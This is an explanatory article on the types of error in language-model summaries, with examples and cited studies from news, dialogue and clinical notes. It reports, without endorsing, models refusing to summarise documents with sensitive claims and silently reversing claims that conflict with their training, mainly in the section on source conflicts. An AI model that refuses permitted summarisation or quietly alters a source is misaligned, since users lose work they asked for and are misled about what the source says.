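# Types of Error in Language-Model Summaries: Incorrect, Confused, Missing, Fabricated and Out-of-Context Information

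## What does it mean for a summary to depart from its source?

A summary shortens a text, called the *source*, while keeping the content a reader needs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarise meetings, news articles and medical notes, and many readers of those summaries never open the source. A summary departs from its source when a reader who trusts it would get the wrong idea of what the source contains.

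Researchers call most such departures *hallucination*. The usual definition, given by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, is generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The term suits inventions better than omissions, because an omission leaves no generated text for a checker to mark.

Take the record of one short meeting:

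> Priya opened the meeting at 10:00. Marco reported that the March test of the new pump failed on 2 of 40 runs. Dana said the supplier blamed a faulty seal. Priya said that if the April test passed, the team might order 500 units. Marco asked for a second supplier. No decision was made.

### Copying and rewriting

A program can shorten this record in two ways. An *extractive* summariser copies sentences from it. It might keep Marco's sentence about the March test and Priya's about the 500 units, and drop the rest. An *abstractive* summariser writes new sentences, such as "The new pump failed 5% of its March test runs, which the supplier puts down to a faulty seal." That sentence merges two remarks, leaves out who made them and turns 2 of 40 into a percentage. It is accurate, but each of those changes could have introduced an error. Language models write abstractive summaries unless a user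 asks for quotations.

The model receives the instruction and the source as one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, describe this as predicting the next token from the previous ones. Every choice is influenced by both the source, which is part of the sequence, and the patterns the model learned from its training text.

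That loop does not compare the finished sentence with the source, although a user can ask for such a check as a separate step. Cossio (2025) points out in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that factual accuracy is not an explicit goal of the procedure. The output is accurate only to the extent that the likely tokens are also the right ones. After the words "the March test failed on", the token "2" should be far more likely than "12" because "2" appears in the source. But "12" is also possible, and the resulting sentence reads just as well.

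Copying sentences from the source prevents this kind of mistake. Wrong names and wrong verbs "can never happen within extracted sentences", as Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) observe in *Extractive is not Faithful*, but copied sentences can still mislead when they are put together. They asked people to examine 1,600 extractive summaries, made by 16 systems from 100 news articles, and 30.3% had at least one problem. In a summary of an article about Mount Everest, a system placed the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" just before "to clean up the trash", so that the climbers seemed to have died cleaning up the trash. The most common problem, in 15.4% of the summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" whose referent was left out of the summary, which confuses readers more often than it misinforms them. Pronouns and similar phrases that pointed to the wrong thing appeared in 3.9%, and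 false connections like the Everest one in 1.1%.

Rewording the source can introduce errors into a summary, and how many depends on the model. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) reviews earlier work that found more errors across summarisation systems the further summaries moved from the source's wording. *UniSumEval* (2024) found the same pattern among open-source models and systems older than large language models, but not among the proprietary models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo. The method in *BLooP* (2026) pushed language models to reuse the source's wording, and human evaluators judged the results more faithful and no harder to read.

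Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Annotators who did not know which summaries were human-written rated the human ones higher on faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. But they rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more coherent than the human ones, so a reader who judges a summary by how well it reads could prefer a less faithful one.

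### Claims, faithfulness and factuality

To check a summary, a reader has to split it into *claims*, which are single statements that can each be checked against the source. The sentence about the 5% failure rate and the faulty seal contains at least two claims, and one could be wrong while the other is right.

Attributions and degrees of certainty both need care. The claim-extraction instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treat "X says Y" as a claim about what X said, even where Y is speculation. "Marco reported that the test failed on 2 of 40 runs" is therefore a claim about Marco, and would stay true if he had miscounted, whereas "The test failed on 2 of 40 runs" is a claim about the pump. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. "The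 team will order" and "the team might order" differ in the same way.

*Faithfulness* is agreement between a summary and its source, whether or not the source is true. *Factuality* is agreement between a statement and the world. An example from Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, pulls the two apart. A user gives a model a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where the Games took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris". The answer is true and unfaithful. "Mars" would have been false and faithful. (Some papers use "factuality" for agreement with the source, as Ji and colleagues note, so the word needs checking wherever it appears.)

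For a summary, the source normally takes precedence over other information, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues make that choice part of a formal definition of hallucination. An evaluator first fixes a *reference world*, which specifies what counts as true, and a *conflict policy*, which determines which source of information takes precedence when two disagree. Each claim in the output is then labelled true, false or unknown, and the output counts as hallucinated if at least one claim is false. In their worked example, an article gives a company's revenue as $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. A summary saying that the company "exceeded" expectations contains a false claim, and the evaluator can tell without knowing anything about the company, because the policy makes the article the only authority.

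Models do not always keep to that policy when a source conflicts with what they learned in training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair followed the same template and presented their main claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agreed with what the models had learned and the other contradicted it. Every model summarised the contradicting documents less faithfully. When the prompt was a plain request for a summary, the gap between the two kinds of document ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap and faithfully summarised only 66.7% of the contradicting documents.

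That figure reflects refusals as well as altered claims, because the researchers counted a refusal as a failure. They accepted a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time, which a user would notice, and reversed the claim without warning in 1.3% of cases. Tulu-3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, reversed the claim without warning in 46.9% of cases at one stage of its training. On topics where the models had no firm prior answer, the gap was close to zero. A summary of a meeting about pumps should therefore be fairly safe from this failure, but a summary of a patient's mistaken account of an illness would be much less safe.

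### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

The Olympics answer contradicts its source, but other unfaithful claims contradict nothing in theirs. No sentence in the meeting record gives evidence about where the pump comes from, so an evaluator would label a claim about its origin "unknown" unless they also stipulated that the record was complete. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gave summarisation research its standard terms for this difference. An *intrinsic* error misrepresents something in the source, while an *extrinsic* error adds something that isn't there.

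Their main example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had chosen to run for mayor of London. The article names Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system produced the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not say that he had held it. Another system changed Goldsmith's first name to "Nigel", an extrinsic error because that name appears nowhere in the article. A third dated the election to 2016, which is correct but also extrinsic, because the article does not give the year.

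Maynez and colleagues then had three annotators mark the errors in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, 63.3% to 71.5% of the machine summaries contained an extrinsic error and 16.9% to 19.9% an intrinsic one. These systems are long obsolete, so their error rates are only of historical interest. The question of how much unsupported material is true, which the correct date raised, still applies.

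Maynez and colleagues found that very few hallucinations were true. Even for the best system, over 90% were wrong. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) reported a quite different result. It labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in summaries by BART, another model of that period. Of these, 15.5% were unsupported by the article but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. In one summary, BART had expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct. The two studies used different models and also counted different things. Maynez and colleagues accepted a summary as factual only if everything in it was true, while Cao and colleagues judged each item separately, so a true title could count as factual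 even if the date beside it was false.

Whether a true addition is a fault depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept factual additions that improved the summary, and they acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this. Ji and colleagues describe tolerance for unsupported material in summarisation as very low. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues note that human writers often deliberately use outside knowledge to explain a term or supply background. In their test, which checked claims against the source alone, human summaries scored below the average of the five models on only one of five datasets, the one whose instructions invited such explanations.

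Bang and colleagues have since used "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with a model's *training data*, and they class unsupported material in a summary as an intrinsic error. Here, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have the meanings that Maynez and colleagues gave them.

### Five errors in one meeting record

Dividing errors into intrinsic and extrinsic is too coarse for someone who has to correct a summary. A wrong number and a remark credited to the wrong person are both intrinsic errors, but they require different checks. A finer division has five types, and the meeting record can be used to illustrate each one.

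| Type | Definition | Example in a summary | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect information | A detail from the source restated with a wrong value | "failed on 12 of 40 runs" | 2 of 40 runs |
| Confused information | Details that are all in the source but joined wrongly | "Dana asked for a second supplier" | Marco asked; Dana passed on the supplier's explanation |
| Missing information | Something in the source that the summary needed for its purpose and left out | No mention that nothing was decided | "No decision was made" |
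| Fabricated information | A claim with no basis in the source, even if it happens to be true | "The pump is made in Turin" | Nothing about where the pump comes from |
| Out-of-context information | A detail repeated accurately but without the condition, speaker, time or scope that fixed its meaning | "Priya said the team might order 500 units" | Priya said so on condition that the April test passed |

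Published classifications use other names, such as "numerical error" in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) and "speaker misattribution" in *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026).

None of the four example sentences looks wrong on its own. The extra digit in "12 of 40" raises the failure rate from 5% to 30%, and a reader can catch it only by checking the record. "Dana asked for a second supplier" is harder to catch, because the record does mention Dana, the request and the second supplier. The line about the 500 units would pass an even closer check, because Priya did say those words, but the summary leaves out the "if".

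The Turin claim is extrinsic, and the wrong number and the wrong speaker are intrinsic. The missing decision is neither, because Maynez and colleagues classified stretches of text in the summary, and an omission leaves no text to classify. A checker can find it only by starting from the record and asking what a reader of the summary would need.

Fabrication in real summaries tends to be harder to notice than a stray Italian city. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models for such errors, includes a news article which says that an airport ramp agent started work at 5 a.m. and was due to finish at 2:30 p.m. In its summary, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model released in 2024, added details that such an article might well have contained. It wrote that the agent had been working overtime and "was reportedly exhausted", and that Alaska Airlines was investigating the cause of the error.

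The five types of error apply to individual claims, and one sentence can contain several claims. For example, "Dana said the Turin-made pump failed on 12 of 40 runs" would contain three errors if the speaker and the number were wrong and the pump's origin were invented. Correcting one would leave the other two.

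## How does incorrect information differ from confused information?

Incorrect and confused information are both intrinsic errors. To tell them apart, an evaluator checks whether each part of the false claim, such as a person, number, date or action, appears in the source. The information is confused if every part appears there but the summary has combined them wrongly. It is incorrect if a part that appears nowhere in the source has replaced the correct one.

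By this test, "failed on 12 of 40 runs" is incorrect because 12 doesn't appear in the meeting record, and "Dana asked for a second supplier" is confused because only the link between Dana and the request is false. A fabricated detail such as "made in Turin" is also absent from the record, but it doesn't replace anything there, whereas the 12 replaces a 2.

One summary sentence can contain both types. In an example from *DIAL-SUMMER*, an AI assistant suggests watching "Young Sheldon" on Netflix. The user has only the streaming service Peacock, so the assistant suggests "Brooklyn 99" instead. In the summary, the assistant suggests "Brooklyn 90" and "Young Sheldon" on Peacock. The "90" is incorrect because that number does not appear in the conversation. The pairing of "Young Sheldon" with Peacock is confused because both appear in the conversation, but the assistant never suggested watching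 the show there.

### Wrong values

Wrong numbers and dates are the simplest cases of incorrect information. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested an AI scribe, a tool that drafts clinical notes, on simulated conversations about patients' medicines. Of 2,160 details, the scribe recorded 36 wrongly and missed 10. It recorded a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg, and it got nine dates of birth wrong. Writing "the February test" in a summary of the meeting would be the same sort of error, because March and April are the only months in the record.

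Negation needs more care. If the record has "No decision was made" and the summary has "A decision was made", checking each word against the record would reveal no error, so the check has to compare values instead. The summary changes the decision's status from "not made" to "made", which makes the claim incorrect. The scribe made a similar mistake when it recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known".

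This error can make up a sizeable share of the faulty sentences in clinical notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 experiments on notes from 25 primary-care consultations, using GPT-4, a model from 2023. Doctors compared 12,999 sentences with the transcripts and found 191 that the transcripts did not support. Of these, 56 were negations, which contradicted something said in the consultation. The researchers considered negations the most concerning type, partly because a later reader may be unable to tell which of two conflicting statements is true.

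A summary can also reverse a finding without adding or dropping a "not". In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which tested summaries of reports on clot removal in stroke patients, one model recorded a successful procedure as unsuccessful.

A changed verb can distort a summary just as much. Dana said in the meeting that the supplier "blamed" a faulty seal. If a summary changed "blamed" to "denied", every name would be right but the supplier's position would be reversed. The claim would be incorrect because "denied" appears nowhere in the record. Published studies often classify this error differently. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) defines a "relation error" as a wrong verb, preposition or adjective that distorts how entities relate to each other, so a count of relation errors can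 include both incorrect and confused information.

### Wrong links

The most obvious way to confuse information is to attribute a remark to the wrong speaker, but an unclear pronoun can also cause confusion. In the sentence "The supplier blamed a faulty seal, and if the April test passed, the team might order 500 of them," the writer meant pumps, but a reader would think the team might order 500 seals. The FRANK scheme, which has seven error types, classes pronoun mistakes like this as coreference errors.

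*Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar case, in which GPT-3.5 kept a running summary of conversations between a user and a chatbot. One user had given in to their daughters and got them a cat. The summary recorded "a cat named Angie, which the user gave in to". The researchers examined the summaries of 100 conversations by hand and found "incorrect relationships", meaning wrong causes or references, in 3.2% of the content. Fabricated facts made up 2.7% and missing details 3.9%. Those rates are low, and the model is now long out of date. But errors were hard to correct, because the model wrote each new summary from only the previous summary and the latest session and could not go back to the original conversation.

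Summaries can also merge two events or two people into one. For example, "The April test failed on 2 of 40 runs" gives April the result of the March test. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) produced the same error outside summarisation by asking language models for biographies using names that several people share. It took 500 such names from Wikipedia, each with 4.6 entries on average. The models wrote paragraphs that combined true claims about different people as if they described one person.

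A summary can mislead by changing the order of events, even when it keeps everyone's words the same. In the meeting, Dana passed on the supplier's explanation before Marco asked for a second supplier. A summary that put Marco's request first would make Dana seem to be defending the supplier. *DIAL-SUMMER* found many errors of this kind. In one conversation, a user asked for fun shows to watch in the morning, got three suggestions from the assistant and then explained that they had meant talk shows. The summary moved that explanation into the opening request, so the assistant appeared to have ignored it.

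A summary can also add a cause that the source doesn't give. "Marco asked for a second supplier because of the faulty seal" is plausible, but Marco gave no reason. Causal errors accounted for 20 of the 191 unsupported sentences that Asgari and colleagues found. One of their prompts told GPT-4 not to link causes to medical conditions unless the physician had done so. A summary that states such a link as fact has confused the information, since both halves of the sentence are in the source and only the causal link is new.

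### How often conversation summaries contain these errors

To count errors like these, *DIAL-SUMMER* started with 200 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each with at least four turns. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, summarised each one. Two annotators checked every summary for ten kinds of error, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They discarded eight conversations because the conversation or its summary was of low quality, which left 192.

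Some of the ten kinds concern whole turns of the conversation and others concern the content of a turn. Three of them matter most here, and the researchers illustrate them with a conversation about a steak and mushroom recipe:

- *Speaker misattribution* means that the summary swaps the speakers or refers to the wrong one. In the example, the assistant finds the recipe "very yummy", although the user said so.
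- *Wrong linking* means that the summary joins the wrong items from the conversation. "Roasted beets and potato salad" becomes "roasted potato and beet salad".
- *Changed meaning* means that the summary alters a word or phrase in a way that changes what a speaker meant. The steak and mushroom recipe becomes a steak and tofu recipe.

The first two are confused information. The tofu is incorrect information, but "changed meaning" is a broader category that also covers exaggeration, misread idioms and questions rewritten as statements. (Reported speech turned into fact has a category of its own, "viewpoint distortion".)

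Of the 192 summaries, 70.3% had at least one hallucination, and most kinds of hallucination occurred in roughly 15–30% of summaries. Errors in the content of a turn, which include wrong linking, changed meaning and added material, affected 62%. Hallucinations at the level of speakers and turns are a cleaner measure of confused information. These affected 24% of summaries, which put turns in the wrong order or gave words to the wrong speaker. The category also covers assumptions about a speaker's identity, but the annotators found none.

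These conversations had only two participants, labelled "Human" and "Assistant", so there was less to mix up than in a meeting of five colleagues. But the annotators were fairly strict about changes of meaning, which raises the overall rate.

The balance between wrong values and wrong links also depends on the field. *CHI* (2026) divided errors in summaries into entity, relation and quantity errors. Relation errors were the largest group in news (42.5%), legal texts (48.9%) and medical texts (51.8%), while quantity errors were the largest in financial texts (39.2%). *CHI* identifies a relation by extracting a subject, a verb and an object, so a wrong verb could be grouped with a wrong speaker. The figures suggest that numbers most need checking in financial summaries, while medical summaries need more attention to who did what.

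### The wrong patient's transplant

In a clinic, a wrong link can put another person's illness in a patient's record. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, in January and February 2026. All used Abridge, a commercial tool that drafts notes from the audio of a visit. Some described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant status to the patient. In another case, a nurse came into the room with messages about a different patient's chemotherapy order, and the draft included that discussion.

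Drafts can similarly link a treatment to the wrong condition. One specialist prescribed certain medicines for overactive bladder, but the drafts linked them to recurrent urinary tract infections, which made the prescriptions look inappropriate. The clinicians also corrected details that were simply wrong, such as misspelt names of less common medicines.

Seventeen of the 30 interviewees said they edited drafts to keep the record accurate. The interviews show that these errors occur in routine care, but not how often. Most interviewees had used the tool for more than 50 visits, so they had many chances to see a rare mistake.

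The language model may not always be at fault. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, explains that such tools first turn the audio into a transcript, and may then group the speech by speaker and assign each speaker a role. If the software assigns a role wrongly, it can record a statement word for word but attribute it to the wrong person. A clinician's question may then become something the patient reported, or a family's medical history may become the patient's own. If the transcript says that the patient has had the transplant, a model that summarizes it accurately will still write a note that is wrong about the visit. Only the recording or someone who was in the room can correct it.

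### Why confused claims are hard to spot

A reader can catch an incorrect value by searching the source for it. The names and numbers in a confused claim all appear in the source, so the reader has to find the passage that connects them and check whether the summary connects them in the same way.

Automated checkers have the same difficulty. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) presents a method for flagging invented names, dates and citations, but acknowledges that many factual errors link real entities incorrectly. In those cases "there is no single hallucinated entity to detect". *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) tested how well language models detect errors in several languages and found that wrong entities were consistently easier to catch than wrong relations. The models were worse at detecting wrong relations in dialogue summaries than in question answering,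 because the error was often buried in a longer account.

Splitting a summary into separate claims is normally good practice, but it can make confused information harder to detect. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test of this weakness from 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes. They had GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, break each summary into events. They then shuffled the events and had the model write a new text in which they happened in the new order. In their main example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up and Amy later goes out with John. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

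The researchers measured how well each checker could rank correct summaries above shuffled ones, on a scale where 50% is no better than guessing. FactScore, a method that splits a text into single facts and verifies each one, scored 50.5% with GPT-4o mini. The same model scored 64.2% when it read each summary whole, the best result of any checker they tested. That score rose to 68.8% when 80–90% of the pairs of events were out of order, and fell to 58.6% when only 5–15% were. Newer models may well do better at reading a whole summary, but they would not fix the fact-by-fact method, because it verifies each event separately and never compares their order. Zheng and colleagues' own method adds a separate check on the sequence of events, and it outperformed the earlier fact-by-fact methods.

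However, confused information is not always harder to catch than incorrect information. *DIAL-SUMMER* asked four language models to find each kind of error, and guessing would again score 50%. On wrong linking, three of them scored only 53–58%, and GPT-5 scored 69%. All four scored 48–55% on changed meaning, but three reached 70–73% on misattributed speakers. The researchers suspect that the models were more tolerant of altered wording than the human annotators. Unlike a wrong number, a change from "asked" to "insisted" cannot be confirmed as an error just by looking it up.

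An older trial with Claude 3.5 Sonnet helps even less in ranking the two types. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) planted 39 errors in a table of findings from research documents, including wrong dates and swapped contents in some rows and columns. They then asked the model to check the table, and it caught 2 of the errors.

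### A wrong number that occurs elsewhere in the source

Suppose a summary of the meeting says that Priya said the team might order 40 units if the April test passed. The true figure is 500, but 40 appears in the record as the number of runs in the March test. The claim is confused rather than incorrect, even though it looks like a wrong value, because every part of it is in the source and the 40 belongs to something else. A reader who searches the record for "40" will find it, so they also have to check what the 40 counts.

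Now suppose the summary gives the failures as "10 of 40 runs", and the digits 10 appear in the record only because the meeting opened at 10:00. It makes more sense to call this claim incorrect than confused, because a time of day is not a count of failures. The test for confused information must therefore also require the value to be the same kind of thing in both places, such as a count in both or a date in both. The evaluator does not have to know how the model arrived at the number, which cannot be determined from the summary alone.

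Even the qualified test is less reliable for long sources. *LongNovel* (2026) evaluates error detection on stretches of novels up to about 100,000 tokens long. In a text of that length, almost any small number will appear somewhere as a count of something, so nearly every wrong count would qualify as confused. An evaluator can avoid this by searching only the passages about the same event. *LongNovel* sorts errors partly by the kind of detail affected, with "numerical" and "temporal" hallucinations alongside "relation" and "causal" ones. To plant errors, it gave language models the names, numbers and other entities from a correct summary and had them rewrite the summary. A planted numerical error could therefore reuse a genuine number from the story.

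Details with only two possible values raise the same problem in short texts. In the summaries of stroke reports, the wrong side of the body accounted for 44.7% of all hallucinations. Writing "right" instead of "left" is incorrect information if the report mentions only the left side, but it may be confused information if the report mentions both. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* suggests that the reports repeat the terms for sides and vessels so often that models combine them wrongly, which would make many of these errors confused information. Counting each type properly would require checking which sides each report mentions.

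## When is information fabricated, and when is it a fair inference?

A fabricated claim has no basis in the source, but many claims go beyond the source without being fabricated, so evaluators need to decide how much inference to allow. The four examples below all go beyond the meeting record, each further than the one before.

| Case | Example in a summary | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary implication | "At least three people spoke" | The record reports remarks by Priya, Marco and Dana |
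| Likely inference | "Priya chaired the meeting" | Priya opened it, which a chair usually does |
| True outside knowledge | "a faulty seal, which can make a pump leak" | General knowledge about pumps, but nothing in the record |
| Invented detail | "The pump is made in Turin" | None |

Stating something the source necessarily implies is not an error. Maynez and colleagues' definition of hallucination explicitly excludes anything a reader can infer from the source. The remarks about leaks and Turin are both fabricated under the definition used here, although the one about leaks is unlikely to hurt anyone. The claim that Priya chaired the meeting is harder to classify, because the record makes it probable but doesn't establish it.

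### A logical test for support

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) turn a similar ordering into formal definitions in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. They write *D* for the source document, *E* for knowledge about the outside world and *s* for a sentence in the summary. The symbol ⊨ means that if everything on its left is true, the sentence on its right must also be true.

- *Supported*: *D* ⊨ *s*. The source alone guarantees the sentence.
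- *Out-dependent*: *D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s*. The source guarantees the sentence only in combination with outside knowledge.
- *Fabricated*: *D* ∪ *E* ⊭ *s*, and *D* does not contradict *s*. Neither the source nor outside knowledge guarantees the sentence.
- *Contradicting*: *D* ⊨ ¬*s*. The source guarantees that the sentence is false.

One example of an out-dependent sentence comes from a summary of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The article describes how he "collected his sixth" green jacket, and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. This is correct, but readers can confirm it from the article only if they know that Masters champions receive a green jacket.

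The out-dependent label covers two different uses of outside knowledge. In the golf summary, the model used it to interpret something in the article. In the Juncker summary, BART used it to add Mr Juncker's title and first name, which the article did not contain. Few people would call the golf sentence a fabrication, but Juncker's title fits the definition used here. Ding and colleagues would call both out-dependent, so their "fabricated" category is narrower than the one used here.

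Ding and colleagues' category of fabricated information is also broader in one respect. In another example from their data, golfers hit five holes-in-one in one day, equalling a record from 2002. Camilo Villegas hit two of the five, and the summary credits him with tying the record. Ding and colleagues label this fabricated, but the article contains both the record and his two shots. The summary joins them wrongly, so the claim is confused information.

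This scheme has no separate category for likely inferences. The record does not guarantee that Priya chaired the meeting, even with general knowledge about meetings, so the claim would fall into the same category as Turin. Ding and colleagues similarly instructed judge models that a sentence may be less certain than the source, but a more certain one is a candidate for the "fabricated" label. That seems harsh on a reasonable guess, but it suggests marking the guess as one, as in "Priya opened the meeting and may have chaired it."

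### Circumstantial inference

This sort of guess is easy to make when summarizing conversations, because people rarely tell each other what they both know. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton, 2024) describes a chat in which Greg tells Betsy that he has to stay late at work and asks her to pick up Johnny. Betsy can't, and reminds Greg that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son". He probably is, but neither of them says so, and Johnny could be the child of only one of them.

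The researchers call this a *circumstantial inference*, a claim supported by circumstantial but not direct evidence in the conversation. They found it by asking GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, two models from 2023, to summarise dialogues from two collections, one of short chats made up by linguists and one of spoken conversations. Two professional fact-checkers with training in linguistics marked every part of a summary that misrepresented the dialogue or lacked sufficient evidence. A linguist among the researchers then sorted the errors into types.

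Over 30% of the summaries contained at least one inconsistency (23% for GPT-4 and 40% for Alpaca-13B). Earlier work had found inconsistencies in fewer than 5% of GPT-3's summaries of news articles. About 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% of BART's.

BART's summaries had inconsistencies in 35% of cases, so it was not more accurate than GPT-4 overall. Over half of its errors were logical ones, such as wrong verbs and negations. GPT-4's summaries misstated the dialogue less often but included more guesses. These rates are weak evidence about current models, but the difference suggests that a more capable summariser can produce errors that look like good comprehension. The automatic detectors of the time were poor at finding such errors.

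Ramprasad and colleagues don't think every circumstantial inference is a fault. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A summary for an outsider may have to supply what the speakers left out. They also point out that inferring that a patient has diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar has higher stakes than inferring that two people are related.

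The strength of the evidence also varies. In another of their examples, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton Cameron's daughter. The researchers find this plausible, but people also call their partners "honey", so the word is much weaker evidence than the kindergarten run was in Johnny's case. An evaluator could accept one of these claims and reject the other.

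### Invented details

Invented details have no evidence behind them in the source. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents the PDSQI-9, a form doctors use to score AI summaries of patients' notes. The form separates invented details from distorted ones. It defines *fabrication* as made-up information, including plausible facts that do not exist, and *falsification* as changing a critical detail so that it no longer matches the notes. For example, a summary falsifies the notes if it says a patient has active cancer when the doctor wrote that the last follow-up study was negative for it.

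Falsification corresponds roughly to incorrect information. Distinguishing it from fabrication helps whoever corrects the summary, because an editor can replace a falsified detail with the true version from the notes, but the notes have no true version of a fabricated detail, so the editor can only delete it or ask the doctor. The form scores both under accuracy, where a major error with an overt falsification or fabrication lowers the summary's score to 2 out of 5. A summary that accurately repeats a doctor's own mistake contains neither.

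A reasonable inference can also turn into a falsification. The form gives the example of a patient who had symptoms of COVID but turned out not to have it. If a summary lists COVID as a diagnosis, that is a falsification because the rest of the notes rule it out, even though the symptoms support it.

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), who work for the clinical documentation software company Augnito, discuss a note about a man with stomach pain. One claim they examine for this visit is that he has a family history of colorectal cancer. They class it as a fabrication because he had mentioned only his father's stomach problems.

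The sample note published with the conversation also contains details that would be easier to miss. It gives the patient's age as 54, although nobody mentions an age. It also records "a 15 pack-year history" of smoking, where one pack-year means a pack a day for a year. The patient had said he smoked for about fifteen years, but not how much. The figure looks like a translation of his answer into medical language, but it is right only if he smoked a pack a day.

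### Where do the added facts come from?

A model might add such details because it remembers them from its training data. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, looked for evidence of this. They had 14 models, all now old, summarise 1,278 news articles. GPT-3.5 split each summary into separate facts and checked whether the article supported them. The researchers then examined 100 of the unsupported statements by hand, all from the better-performing models.

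In 83 of the 100 errors, the model had misread the article. Only 17 introduced an outside fact, and 11 of those came from OLMo 7B, a small model with public training data. The researchers therefore looked at 50 errors from OLMo and found that 23 introduced outside facts. Of these, 20 contained something specific enough to trace, and 7 added information about time, such as a date. For each traceable fact, the researchers sampled ten relevant documents from the training data, and found no evidence for any of the facts.

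The same study had more success with computer code. When models imported software packages that did not exist, up to 72% of the invented names, depending on the model, appeared in the training data the researchers searched.

The result for summaries does not prove that OLMo made the facts up, because ten documents are a tiny sample of a training set and a model can learn a fact that no document states outright. But it also does not support the idea that a model's additions are recalled background knowledge. Nor does it explain why models add details, particularly when a source contains little information.

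### Should a true addition count as an error?

Nobody defends an invented family history of cancer. Researchers disagree about additions that are true, or probably true.

Under a strict rule, anything the source does not support is an error. Ravichander and colleagues apply this rule to summaries and count unsupported facts as errors "even if they are factually correct". *From Tokens to Semantics* has separate codes for "Unsupported Inference" and "Detail Fabrication" in financial summaries, but treats both as hallucinations.

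The main argument for strictness is that readers assume everything in a summary came from the source. They can't tell a true addition from a false one without checking, and most will not check. Only about half of the additions that Cao and colleagues found in BART's summaries could be confirmed as true.

A strict rule is also easier to apply, because an evaluator needs only the source. Ding and colleagues' annotators had to search the web and cite a reliable page for every out-dependent sentence. Cao and colleagues also had to search for outside evidence.

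A lenient rule allows additions that help the reader and do no harm. Cao and colleagues argue that adding Juncker's title gives useful background to a reader who has never heard of him. Maynez and colleagues similarly argue that sports reports are better when the writer understands the game.

The argument is stronger in medicine, because a clinical note is supposed to interpret what the patient said. The man with stomach pain had taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months, and his doctor ordered a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers. The doctor never said "peptic ulcer disease", but Vachhani and colleagues consider it a valid inference and think a note without it would be incomplete. They warn that penalising such inferences could lead developers to train models that leave out necessary reasoning.

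It is hard to decide what does no harm. Vachhani and colleagues also accept the line "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist", meaning a referral to a stomach specialist, because clinical guidelines recommend it. The advice may be sound, but the doctor never mentioned a referral, so the note records a plan the doctor did not make, and a colleague who reads it later has no way of knowing that. The sample note also lists peptic ulcer disease without a "likely", although the doctor was still waiting for test results.

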